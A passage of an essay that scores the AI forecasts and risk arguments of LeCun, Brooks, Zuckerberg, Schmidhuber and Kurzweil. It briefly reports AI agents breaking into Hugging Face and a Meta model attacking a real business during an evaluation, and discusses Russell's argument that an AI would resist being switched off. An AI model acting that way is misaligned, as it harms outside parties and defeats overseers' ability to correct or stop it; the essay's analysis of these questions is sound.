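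One can check this by changing the question. In 2024, Freethink gave the example of asking how many vegetables are on a plate after someone puts a tomato and a carrot on it, turns it upside down, and then turns it the right way up again. Anyone who pictures the scene will say none, but language models of the time often got such questions wrong. Chow, Mao and colleagues built PhysBench, a much larger test with 10,002 items that combine video, images and text. They found that models trained on both pictures and words had an "extremely limited" ability to comprehend physical phenomena. In other tests, such models sometimes answered physics questions correctly without correctly identifying what was in the scene.

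So LeCun had good grounds for doubting that these models understood the physical world as people do. That evidence is now old, because developers have replaced the models that Freethink and Chow and colleagues wrote about, and the newest systems may do much better. Either way, his 2022 forecast was wrong, because language models learned the particular thing he said they would never learn.

### Why he calls language models a dead end

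LeCun made his fullest case against language models when he returned to the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said an intelligent system needs to understand the physical world, remember things persistently, reason and plan. Language models, he said, could do none of these except in a very primitive way, and they "certainly can't plan".

Part of his case is a calculation about data. A large language model of the time trained on about 10¹³ tokens of roughly two bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and LeCun estimated that the optic nerve carries about 20 million bytes a second. This gives

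text: 10¹³ × 2 = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁵ bytes.

By this estimate, the child has taken in about fifty times as much data as the model, although a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read the model's training text. LeCun concluded that most human knowledge comes from observing the world and acting in it.

LeCun's numbers are uncertain. In another interview, quoted in Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models*, he said the optic nerve carries one million bytes a second, a twentieth of the earlier figure. He still concluded that human-level intelligence was "never going to happen" through training on text alone. Fridman raised a more basic objection, that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may carry far more useful knowledge than a byte of vision. Much of what a child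 sees also barely changes from one moment to the next. And people born blind grow up just as intelligent, which suggests that intelligence does not depend on how much data passes through the optic nerve. LeCun could reply that they still learn by touching and moving things. That is a reason to think intelligence needs contact with some kind of world, but his calculation does not show that it does.

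LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action the machine might take. The machine can then plan by searching for a series of actions that leads to a given goal. Such a model is hard to learn from video because much of a video is unpredictable. When a camera pans across a room, for example, nobody can predict the carpet's texture before it comes into view. A language model avoids this problem because it can give a probability to every token in a finite vocabulary. Nobody knows how to do the same usefully for every possible frame of video, and LeCun says he and his colleagues at Meta spent about ten years trying.

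He therefore wants machines to stop predicting the details. In his design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a network called an encoder turns an image or video clip into a summary made of numbers. An encoder also summarizes a damaged or altered copy, and another network tries to predict the first summary from the second. The summaries can leave out whatever is impossible to predict, much as physicists calculate the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. Researchers have to design the training to keep the encoder from learning to produce the same summary for everything, which would make the predictions perfect but useless.

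LeCun says a pure language model just produces one token after another and does no such search. He told Manyika that some newer systems do search, by writing many candidate answers and using a second network to choose the best, but he considered them "no longer pure LLMs" and their search very primitive. He was less generous in another 2026 conversation, quoted in Gamble's *AI for the Real World*, where he said that language models have no ability "to really search for an answer".

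This exception for impure models protects some of his statements better than others. In May 2025, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he told the interviewer Alex Kantrowitz that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI. If a language model with further training and other software attached reaches human level, he can say, as Ng can, that scaling alone did not do it. The exception helps much less with his remark at Brown, which was about an industry that had attracted hundreds of billions of dollars. The leading companies are not relying on pure language models, and if their systems reach human level, the investors will have been right in every way that matters to them.

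Events in 2026 count against LeCun's statement that language models cannot plan. OpenAI's agents had to carry out many steps in a sensible order to break into Hugging Face. This is planning in the ordinary sense of the word, though LeCun could say it is not planning in his sense because the agents did not search through a model of the physical world. The slower progress that Naam found on research tasks at OpenAI gives some support to the view that these systems have persistent weaknesses, but it does not show whether a lack of world models is the cause.

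LeCun now has a commercial interest in being right about language models. He is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which Brown University says has raised over $1 billion to develop world models. In *An AI 'godfather' says CEOs hyping job loss are 'extremely destructive'* (Angelo, 2026), he advises people not to listen to chief executives about AI because of their "vested interest" in promoting their own products. The same caution applies to him. But he held this view long before he had a company to promote, and while his employer, Meta, was building its own language models.

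### When he expects human-level AI

LeCun's forecasts of human-level AI are vague, but they are much sooner than Ng's hundreds or thousands of years. In late 2023 he suggested that AI with real common sense was decades away. He told Fridman in March 2024 that getting all the necessary abilities to work together would take "at least a decade and probably much more", which means 2034 at the earliest. He said people had been claiming for 12 to 15 years that human-level AI was close, and had been wrong every time. But he saw a possible path to it and, at 63, hoped for success before he had to retire.

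That October he gave a shorter estimate, writing on X that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". In March he had said it would take at least a decade. He was comparing his view with that of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. Two or three thousand days is roughly five and a half to eight years, and LeCun concluded that he and Altman did not disagree. He added that human-level AI could take much longer, and that it would not arrive in the next year or two.

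LeCun overstated the agreement. Altman was talking about AI vastly smarter than people, so he presumably expected human-level AI sooner. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, thought human-level AI would arrive within five years, according to midian182. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in the same month as LeCun's post that what he called powerful AI could come as early as 2026, though it might take much longer. LeCun expected human-level AI later than any of them, but only by years. It is wrong to quote him as saying that human-level AI was impossible.

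In his 2026 conversation with Manyika, he said there was "no question" in his mind that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He thought this would take a few more conceptual breakthroughs, and he gave no date. In October 2024 he had ruled out human-level AI within two years, a period that ends this month. He was right unless human-level AI is already here, as Kaplan thinks it may be. The rest of his forecast will remain unsettled into the 2030s.

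### Why he does not fear it

LeCun made his most careful argument about AI danger in September 2019, before GPT-3, when he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published the essay *Don't Fear the Terminator* in Scientific American. They argued that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. People connect the two because humans are social primates, and cleverness helped our ancestors gain status over one another. Evolution also gave animals an instinct to survive. AI did not evolve, they wrote, so it has no such instincts unless somebody builds them in.

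LeCun made the same point to Fridman in 2024 by comparing animals. Chimpanzees, baboons and wolves live in groups and compete for rank, while orangutans, which he considers almost as smart as people, are mostly solitary and don't. This argument doesn't depend on slow progress, because it would be as good as it was in 2019 even if a machine far more intelligent than any human appeared next week.

LeCun's argument has a serious weakness, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out when LeCun shared the essay on Facebook. A robot that has to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody gave it a wish to survive or rule. LeCun answered that designers would have to be very stupid not to build safeguards into a powerful machine's objectives.

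LeCun's own description of intelligent machines makes Russell's point harder to dismiss. In the 2022 interview he said that such a machine would have a "critic", a part that learns to predict whether a situation will turn out well or badly. If he pinched Fridman's arm, he said, Fridman would pull back the next time a hand approached. A machine with a critic would have something like fear, and would avoid outcomes it expected to be bad. Those might well include being switched off halfway through a task. So the argument that AI has no natural urge to dominate is sound, but it doesn't show that AI is safe, which still depends on the safeguards.

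LeCun agrees that safeguards are necessary, but his argument for them depends more on how AI develops. He expects engineers to build AI about as intelligent as a cat first and to improve its guardrails as it becomes more capable. He compares this to jet engines, which became extraordinarily reliable after decades of fine-tuning, without any general theory of safe engines. He accepts that some guardrails will be wrong at first, but calls it ridiculous to think that a slight mistake would kill everyone. His approach requires time to correct mistakes between one level of ability and the next. It might work equally well whether human-level AI arrived in 2030 or 2080, provided that the last stretch was slow. If AI went from the intelligence of a cat to that of a genius in a year, engineers would not have decades to fine-tune the guardrails.

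LeCun also expects good AI to stop bad AI. He told Fridman that if one system goes rogue, "my smart AI police" will deal with it. He thinks nobody can get far enough ahead to prevent this, because ideas spread quickly through the industry. As an example, he said that others reproduced AlphaGo within three months. A three-month lead is harmless when AI improves slowly, but it could be decisive if AI were improving very fast. The AI systems doing the policing might also have the same flaw as the rogue one, which is also a problem for Ng's calculation of the odds of extinction.

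The most awkward part of LeCun's case is that his reassurance about safety does not cover language models. He agrees with critics that they are not controllable, and he expects safety to come from the design he thinks will replace them, which he calls objective-driven AI. In that design, a machine chooses its actions by optimising an objective, and engineers write the guardrails into that objective. If the companies he criticises reach human-level AI first, with systems that grew out of language models, he will have been wrong about the method and will also have lost one of his main reasons for calling AI safe.

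LeCun's most quoted dismissal of the danger, "complete B.S." in 2024, is a much weaker argument than any of these because it depends most on AI staying weak. He was asked whether AI would become smart enough to be a threat, and midian182 reports his answer alongside his usual points that language models lack memory, reasoning and planning and are not as smart as a house cat. Progress in AI can undermine these claims about ability, and it has already undermined the one about planning.

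LeCun does see some dangers in AI. He told Fridman that a few companies controlling everybody's information through proprietary AI was "a much bigger danger than everything else", and that locking AI away for safety would make this worse. In May 2026, according to Angelo, he said that some high school students were depressed because they had read that AI would take their jobs and cause human extinction. He called the warnings "extremely destructive". The students' distress may be a good reason to take care in how one warns people, but it doesn't show that the warnings are false. He also said that there was "nothing qualitatively different" between AI and earlier technological revolutions. This is hard to reconcile with his certainty that machines will one day match people in every domain, which no earlier technology did.

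LeCun would probably still dismiss extinction if he expected human-level AI soon, because the argument he made with Zador would not be affected. He also told Manyika that people would remain the bosses of AI research assistants even if the assistants were better scientists. But he would need new reasons to believe that engineers had enough time to get the guardrails right.

### Scoring LeCun's statements

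| Statement | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's silly answers are only failures at maths (2019, by Marcus's account) | Not a forecast | He was explaining the faults of an existing model. |
| GPT-3 is poor at conversation and perhaps mildly useful (2020) | Not a forecast | It was fair at the time and soon out of date. |
| Scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI (2020, 2025) | Open | Companies now combine scaling with other methods. |
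| No model trained on text will learn that an object moves with a pushed table (2022) | Failed | Language models answer such questions correctly, whatever they understand. |
| Language models certainly can't plan (2024) | Failed | This assumes he meant a lasting limit and the ordinary sense of "plan". |
| Human-level AI will take at least a decade and probably much more (March 2024) | Open | Only its arrival before 2034 would refute this. |
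| Human-level AI will take several years if not a decade (October 2024) | Open | He also allowed that it could take much longer. |
| The industry's bet on language models reaching human level is "complete BS" (2026) | Open | Success by systems built on language models would count against him. |
| A small team working in secret will not produce human-level AI within a few years (2026) | Open | The few years have barely begun. |
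| Intelligence does not bring a drive to dominate (2019) | Open | Fast progress does not refute it, but Russell's objection still needs an answer. |
| The idea that AI will threaten humanity is "complete B.S." (2024) | Open | No such catastrophe has happened, but some of his supporting claims about ability have aged badly. |

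## Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

The roboticist Rodney Brooks fits the popular picture of the AI sceptic better than Ng or LeCun does. He was calm about the danger largely because he expected slow progress, and he gave dates for his predictions. Brooks joined the MIT faculty in 1984, ran its AI laboratory and the larger laboratory that replaced it until 2007, and started several robot companies, including iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

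In November 2014, after several famous people outside the field had warned about AI, Brooks told everyone to relax. His Robohub essay, *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), calls it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Brooks gave arguments for his figure, while Ng, who gave a similar one three months later, added that he didn't know.

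Brooks wrote that deep learning had enabled machines to recognise a cat in a picture, but not to know what a cat is, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. The machines had no goals, and they couldn't explain how they knew something or work out what would follow if it were false. He thought a malevolent AI would need all of these abilities, as well as a direct understanding of the world, enough insight into people to outwit them, and hands or other tools more capable than theirs. The Roomba, which he thought had perhaps more intention than any other robot in use, could not tell a person from any other obstacle.

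Brooks compared these missing abilities to landing a winged aircraft on a branch, which engineers had managed only after more than a century of flight. He thought each ability was much harder than that. He wrote that, with spectacular luck, 30 years of work might produce AI with the intentions of a lizard. He expected AI that could successfully turn on people to take "most likely, centuries".

Brooks's dismissal of AI risk depends almost entirely on his forecast that human-level AI is centuries away. But he also cited a review of 95 predictions of human-level AI, concluded from it that "no one knows", and called the time scale a completely open question. If so, he had no good reason to be confident that human-level AI was centuries away.

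Within ten years, AI seemed to have some of the abilities he thought it lacked. A chatbot can explain why a cat is more like a dog than a salamander, discuss what would follow if a fact were false, and describe people's motives. Brooks could reply that it only produces plausible words and still has no hands, but few readers of his essay would have expected AI to produce such plausible words so soon.

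### Why he expected slow progress

Brooks set out his general reasons in *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (2017). He believed human-level AI was possible in principle but "far, far further away" than many pundits said.

One of the seven errors is confusing performance with competence. A person who says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee can also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether anyone can eat it. An image-labelling program of 2017 could produce the same label but could not answer either question, so people who judged it as they would a person greatly overestimated it. Brooks had made a similar argument in *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), where he called fears of runaway AI "not even remotely well grounded". The distinction is useful, but the gap between performance and competence can close.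 Current chatbots can describe the photograph and answer both questions.

Another error is to assume that progress is exponential. Brooks's example was the storage on a $400 iPod, which doubled every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003 to 160 in 2007. Ten more doublings would have given

160 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 160,000 gigabytes by 2017.

The largest iPhone that year had 256 gigabytes, because customers stopped wanting more once their whole music library fitted. Other trends hit a physical limit, or were never exponential. Brooks put AI in the last group. He said deep learning's success was "an isolated event" that had taken thirty years, and that there was no law for predicting when the next one would come.

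This argument has held up poorly. Researchers later found that language models' text prediction improved fairly steadily as developers added data and computing power. That pattern may not last, but for several years companies could improve their models without waiting for another isolated event.

Brooks also thought people underestimate how long new technology takes to spread. He had seen factories still running Windows 3.0, which dates from 1990. A team in Munich had driven an autonomous van for 20 kilometres on a public freeway in 1987, and Brooks thought real deployment of self-driving cars might come four to six decades later, between 2027 and 2047.

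Brooks used these errors to explain the fear of AI as well as the hype. *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, the MIT Technology Review version of the essay, lists AI that might try to destroy us among the fears that mistaken predictions cause. He expected annoying machines, then grumpy ones, then belligerent ones, long before any murderous superintelligence, so people would have time to adapt. Adapting this way, like LeCun's plan to improve guardrails step by step, works only if AI doesn't pass through the early stages too quickly.

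One of Brooks's arguments does not depend on how fast AI progresses. Some risk thinkers had imagined a machine that converts everything within reach into paper clips because making them is its only goal. Brooks replied that a machine clever enough to subvert human society would understand the problems it was causing. But such a machine could understand those problems and still not care about them. If Brooks came to expect human-level AI soon, he could still make this argument but would need to replace most of the others.

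### The list of 1 January 2018

A few months later, Brooks published a list of predictions and promised to review it every New Year's Day until 2050, when he would be 95. It covers three fields: self-driving cars (along with electric and flying ones), robotics and AI, and space travel. He dated the items in three ways:

- "NET", or "no earlier than", means that something will not happen before the given year.
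- "BY" means that it will happen by that year.
- "NIML", or "not in my lifetime", means that it will not happen before 2050.

Some items have both a NET and a BY date, which gives a window. Brooks chose the dates by asking how far a technology had already come. He assumed it was very far off if nobody had demonstrated it in a laboratory, but that it might arrive fairly soon if it was already in wide use and needed only gradual improvement.

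Brooks's list has no date for human-level AI. The closest item is a robot that has a real idea of its own existence or understands people as a six-year-old does, which he did not expect before 2050. Below the AI items, he wrote that the field was "less than 1% of the way" to human-level intelligence and physical ability, and admitted that he had made up the number.

In his first review, *Predictions Scorecard*, Brooks chose green for correct predictions, red for those that were too pessimistic and blue for those that were too optimistic. This system favors pessimists, because slow progress can never make a "no earlier than" (NET) prediction wrong. Someone who had predicted "no earlier than 2100" for every item would have a perfect score so far. Brooks noticed the problem and said he might use pale blue for events that still had not happened years after their NET dates.

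The outcomes below are based on Brooks's latest full scorecard, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, and a shorter update from mid-2026, *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. Some of the verdicts are not his own.

| AI or robotics prediction | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Academics start to discuss the limits of deep learning | By 2017 | Held, but he noted that it was already happening. |
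| The technical press reports limits of deep learning and of game-playing AI | By 2018 | Held. Such articles were appearing by then. |
| The popular press runs stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | Doubtful. Any such story was wrong, since language models use deep learning. |
| Investors realise that a start-up needs more than deep learning | NET 2021 | Untestable. He said nobody could know exactly when this changed. |
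| The field agrees on a "next big thing" beyond deep learning | NET 2023, by 2027 | Held, if language models count as "beyond". |
| The press and researchers stop using the Turing test and Asimov's laws of robotics to measure progress | NET 2022 | Held, by his account. |
| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and avoids obvious repetition | Lab demo NET 2023, in use 2025 | Disputed. He says he was too optimistic. |
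| A robot carries a parcel from a vehicle to inside the front door | Lab demo NET 2025, in use NET 2028 | The first date held. He already counts the second as right. |
| A robot finds its way around almost any American home | Lab demo NET 2026, products NET 2030 and 2035 | The first date held, and the others are open. |
| A robot gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | NET 2028 | Open, though he already counts it as right. |
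| Dexterous robot hands are generally available | NET 2030, by 2040 | Open. Suction grippers have improved much more than fingered hands. |
| An AI system has an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse | NET 2030 | Open. |
| A robot seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open. |
| A robot understands its own existence, or people as a six-year-old does | NIML | Open. |

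### Robots and cars

Brooks's predictions about robots have held up well. In mid-2026 he knew of no laboratory demonstration of a robot that could cope with the steps and clutter of an ordinary home. He says that videos of humanoid robots at home use film sets with wide, clear walkways. He also had not seen a reliable demonstration of any of the tasks in his prediction about elderly care, such as getting someone out of bed. He regrets this, because he had hoped that governments would fund the research before ageing populations ran short of carers.

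Brooks knows robotics well, since iRobot, which he co-founded, has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots and may gain if customers doubt humanoids.

His forecasts for self-driving cars were also much better than the industry's. In January 2026 he listed twenty predictions by executives, eighteen of which had passed their deadlines, and said none had come true. Brooks picked the twenty himself, so they are not a fair sample of expert opinion, but they show that he was disagreeing with a real consensus. He had said driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to expand fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong.

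One of Brooks's predictions about cars may already be wrong. He said that no driverless taxi service in a major American city would offer arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By January 2025 he admitted that Waymo had something that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early. He doesn't accept that it counts, because Waymo's cars need help from remote staff in situations they can't handle, and they don't always stop where the passenger wants.

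A power cut in December 2025 supports his first objection. Waymo cars at dark traffic lights sent so many requests for confirmation that staff fell behind and the cars blocked junctions. But many people would still call a taxi driverless if nobody is in the driver's seat. His second objection is stronger, because the prediction specified arbitrary locations. Brooks took about two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and says the cars rarely dropped him right at his house. The prediction has come close to failing, with more than five years left.

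### Language models

Asked whether he saw language models coming, Brooks answers "No and yes". The "yes" refers to his prediction that a new "next big thing" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that researchers would already have published papers about it. ChatGPT became famous in 2023, and *Attention Is All You Need* had introduced the transformer in June 2017. Brooks says he was lucky with the year.

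One objection is that language models are deep neural networks, so they are not "beyond deep learning". Brooks partly answered this in January 2018, when a reader told him that deep learning was not going away. He replied that he meant only that its hype bubble would burst and AI would get a "new poster child". Language models fit that description. But a prediction that AI would have a new fashion within nine years specified little about what the new systems would be able to do.

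The "no" is more important. Brooks says he "had no idea it would be LLMs". As late as January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT's release, he thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and logic.

Brooks's worst forecast about AI isn't in the table, because he gave it no date. Under the 2018 list, he wrote that no general intelligence would suddenly do all sorts of things that humans can do, and that progress would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come". A point solution does one job, but five years later members of the public were using a single chatbot, which fell short of human-level AI, to translate letters, draft contracts and write software.

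In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He offered this as evidence that AI was a long way from improving itself. His first experience with ChatGPT was bad because it invented functions that didn't exist. But by January 2026 he was praising the "real progress" of AI coding assistants, though he described programming as a narrow field.

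Brooks may have judged his prediction about the conversational agent too harshly. In January 2024 he said that half of it had come true, because ChatGPT could talk aloud without falling into obvious patterns but remembered nothing beyond the current conversation. Two years later he still thought chatbots needed some form of lasting memory, though by then ChatGPT could save details from one conversation and use them in another. If that counts as long-term context, his 2025 date was about right, and he deserves credit for a fairly bold forecast.

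Brooks still expects AI's effects to come slowly. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026), he says that software typically takes 20 years or more to scale up, and that the technologies that reshaped the world economy each needed over 50 years of use at scale. ChatGPT spread much faster than that, but he says software scales slowly partly because firms have to rebuild their work around it, and most have barely started.

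The surprise Brooks describes at most length is how often SpaceX has launched its Falcon 9 rocket. It had launched 46 times when he wrote his list, and 582 times by January 2026. He had made no prediction about Falcon 9, so this doesn't affect his score, but it fits poorly with his expectation that complicated hardware will spread slowly.

### Marking his own work

Brooks grades his own predictions, which he calls a "self appraisal" in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*. His overall verdict has hardly changed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01* he said that none of his predictions had yet proved too pessimistic and that he worried he had been too optimistic. In 2026 he said they had "held up pretty well", though he had been a little too optimistic overall.

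Brooks is open about his methods, but they leave him some room to score his own predictions generously. In 2025 he added a category called "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have happened early but are not what companies had promised, which lets him avoid marking the Waymo prediction as wrong. He used a looser standard for the 50-city prediction, agreeing to count taxis with remote helpers, but this did not hurt his score.

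Brooks says he has never changed the original predictions, but the date for the first restricted driverless taxi service is "no earlier than 2022" in the 2018 list and "no earlier than 2021" in later tables. By his strict definition of "driverless", it hadn't happened by either date.

In January 2023, the Los Angeles Times called most of the predictions "spot-on", according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions, Makes New Ones on Crypto, Metaverse, Robots*. This was a journalist's judgement rather than a systematic grading, and it came too early to account for most of what language models have done since.

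### Which record matters for danger

The track-record argument applies to some real people, including Brooks, who dismissed the danger of AI because they expected slow progress. But a single score for all his predictions would be misleading. He would look like one of the best forecasters of his generation if judged only on robots and taxis, but complacent if judged only on language and programming.

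If AI could do serious harm only by acting in the physical world through robots, Brooks's record on robots is a reason to take his lack of concern seriously. But the relevant forecasts are the ones he got wrong if software and internet access would be enough.

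## Zuckerberg, Schmidhuber and Marcus: speed and danger judged separately

Brooks was calm about AI because he expected it to develop slowly. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), was also calm about it, but he predicted that it would soon see and hear better than people.

### Five to ten years

Zuckerberg described his aim for AI at least three times, and the wording changed. In mid-2015 he told Facebook users the company wanted AI that was better than humans at "vision, listening, etc.", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Facebook's Zuckerberg says robots 'better than humans' are 10 years away*. His researchers were working on software to recognise anything in a photo or video, turn speech into text, translate between any two languages and answer any question in ordinary language.

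That November he added a timeframe. Business Insider's *Mark Zuckerberg wants Facebook to become better than you at hearing* (2015) quotes him telling Fast Company that one goal for the next five to ten years was to "get better than human level at all of the primary human senses", which he listed as vision, hearing, language and "general cognition". He considered taste and smell less urgent.

Including general cognition would, on a natural reading, bring the goal close to human-level AI, but Zuckerberg left it out when he spoke to investors in April 2016. BigDATAwire (2016) reports him saying "I think it's possible" that within five to ten years computers would be better than people at seeing, hearing and language. He added that this did not mean computers "will be thinking or be generally better", according to CIO's *Zuckerberg sees 'better than human' AI in next 10 years*. This is a hedged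 forecast about perception and gives no date for human-level AI.

The ten years ended in April 2026 with mixed results. Software now transcribes clear speech about as well as people do, translates between more languages than anyone can learn, and identifies birds and plants that most people can't name. According to CIO, such systems would have struggled to tell a dog from a cat a few years before Zuckerberg spoke. But people are still better at many everyday kinds of perception, such as following one voice in a noisy room or seeing at a glance how objects in a cluttered scene will move. Zuckerberg was broadly right about the direction and speed of progress, but too optimistic if he meant that computers would beat people at every part of seeing and hearing.

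AGIRecord's *Mark Zuckerberg*, an entry in an anonymous online list of predictions, instead says he wrongly predicted human-level AI by 2026. It bases this on the November 2015 quotation, which it dates to 2016 and treats as a forecast, though it notes that the quotation was a corporate research goal. It doesn't mention that he had told investors that computers would not be thinking.

### "Pretty irresponsible"

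On 23 July 2017, Zuckerberg answered questions in a live video. The Next Web (2017) reported that a viewer had seen an interview in which Musk called AI his largest fear for the future, and asked what Zuckerberg thought. Zuckerberg replied that he was optimistic. He said he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called doing so "pretty irresponsible" in some ways. According to the World Economic Forum (2017), one of his reasons was that AI would save lives by making cars safer.

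Two days later Musk wrote that he had discussed AI with Zuckerberg and that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited". The same day, according to Fortune (2017), Zuckerberg mentioned a new Facebook paper that had won an award at a leading computer vision conference. The award was evidence of Facebook's skill in computer vision, but it had little bearing on Musk's warning about what much more capable machines might do.

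Zuckerberg's two views are easy to reconcile. If computers will soon monitor the road better than drivers do, any delay will lead to more deaths, and frightening the public into delay does harm. He also expected computers to perceive well without thinking, so he could predict rapid progress without predicting a machine that might turn against people. But safer cars show only that some AI is beneficial, so Musk could accept everything Zuckerberg said about cars and still fear a system that could think.

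### Zuckerberg in 2026

Zuckerberg's company now has a division called Meta Superintelligence Labs, so he can no longer reassure people by saying that computers won't think. He has also recently overestimated the speed of progress. *Meta’s Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, is based on a recording of a staff meeting on 2 July. He said at the meeting that over at least the previous four months the development of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user, "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected".

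Meta had restructured around this expectation. When executives planned the changes in January and February, they were "super optimistic" about tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, and senior staff worried that the company would adapt too slowly. In May Meta laid off about 10% of its workforce and moved roughly 7,000 employees to teams focused on AI. Zuckerberg told the July meeting that he expected more significant benefits within three to six months, a period that has only just begun. His disappointment concerns a few months of one company's plans, so it is weak evidence about AI progress in general. It does show that someone who plays down the danger can expect too much of the technology.

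In September Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier" of AI development. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that each laboratory can slow down on its own when safety requires it, and has good reasons to, because people won't want agents that disobey them and a company whose model causes harm faces legal liability. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security without asking competitors to wait. *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces his full post, in which he predicts that any laboratory that neglects alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, "will fall behind".

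Those incentives are real, but they work best against faults that customers notice. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim was another company, and customers choosing an agent may care little about harm to strangers. Liability partly makes up for this, but no court could award damages after the extinction that risk thinkers fear. Meta's own record is another reason for doubt. According to Punto Informatico's *Mark Zuckerberg*, the company's Muse Spark 1.1 attacked a real business in early August during a test by the evaluation firm Irregular.

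Punto Informatico also quotes an August essay in which Zuckerberg warned that a policy delaying American models by even a month could seriously damage the country's lead. Meta had itself accepted a delay of several months. He could reasonably answer that one company's delay leaves its American competitors free to continue, while a policy would hold all of them back. But that also means a company that waits alone may lose ground to those that don't, which is the main argument for acting together.

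Zuckerberg clearly dismissed AI risk in his 2017 remarks, but he has moved some way since. He now calls alignment one of the most important capabilities of an AI system and says other laboratories should bring in independent evaluators too. He opposes a coordinated slowdown, but someone who thought AI quite dangerous might share that policy view, so his 2026 post is not a clear example of risk dismissal.

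### Schmidhuber and Kurzweil

Jürgen Schmidhuber made a bolder forecast than Zuckerberg's. He directs research at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland. BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence* credits him and his colleagues with influential work on long short-term memory, a kind of neural network that many companies used for speech and translation. In The Hindu's *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us* (2017), he said he would be greatly surprised if AI did not become smarter than people "within a few decades". The line above the interview changed this to the next two decades, but he had not set a deadline of 2037.

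His main reason was the falling price of computing. He thought the basic ideas behind AI already existed, and he expected hardware to become a million times cheaper in 30 years, which means the price would halve about every 18 months. He was right that computing power would matter a great deal, since the leading systems of 2026 use enormous amounts of it. His forecast of AI smarter than people is still unresolved and could remain so into the 2040s.

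Schmidhuber's reasons for not worrying about intelligent machines did not depend on when they would arrive. He expected them to be curious, and so very interested in people and in their own origins until they understood both. After that, they would care more about one another and would leave for space, where there is a billion times more sunlight than on Earth. He pointed out that people are much smarter than frogs and have no wish to exterminate them. He thought people should most fear those who share their goals and so compete with them for the same things.

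He immediately admitted the main problem with this argument, which is that people have accidentally wiped out many species. A machine that took land, energy or metal for its own use could do the same to people without any hostility. The greater supply of sunlight in space is reassuring only if the machines leave Earth before they take what people need.

Six years earlier he had been much less reassuring. *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, online by September 2011, contains his answers to an interviewer who was emailing experts about the danger. Asked for the probability that badly made AI would wipe people out, he replied, "Low for the next few months." Asked about the chance that an AI would improve itself to massive superhuman intelligence within hours or days, he answered, "High for the next few decades". One reason was his own Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a program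 that can rewrite any part of itself once it proves that the change will help it reach its goal.

He also thought that attempts to make all AIs provably friendly "seem doomed". He expected that once somebody published a working recipe, many users would build AIs with different goals, some of which would conflict with human goals. Competition for physical resources would then decide which AIs spread. A reader replied that the obvious conclusion was not to publish the recipe.

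In his 2011 answers, Schmidhuber described machines that nobody can guarantee to be safe, and in the 2017 interview he said the same sort of machines would probably have no interest in harming anyone. Someone could believe both, but Schmidhuber would need a reason to expect that the goals that win the competition will leave room for people. He did not give one when other researchers warned of extinction in 2023. In *Verglichen mit der Wasserstoffbombe ist KI mehr als harmlos*, an interview with the German newspaper FAZ, he said that hydrogen bombs could destroy civilisation within two hours and that today's AI was harmless by comparison. That comparison leaves out the smarter machines he expects. He also suspected that some of the researchers just wanted attention.

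The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029, as Business Insider's *KURZWEIL* reports, years earlier than the median researcher expected. That date is about three years away. His essay *Don’t Fear Artificial Intelligence*, which Time's *Ray Kurzweil* dates to 19 December 2014, promises in its subtitle to explain how to make AI safe. In it he wrote that AI would not be the first existential threat. He recalled sitting under his desk during the civil-defence drills of the 1950s, and added that a terrorist might one day create a virus that nobody could stop. Technology, he wrote, has always been a double-edged sword. He was calm about AI arriving early because he thought people could manage the danger, not because he denied it. In a 2024 essay for Time, he warned that an AI general enough to stop an attack could also help someone carry one out, which is a problem for LeCun's idea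 of AI police.

### Marcus's wall and Marcus's warnings

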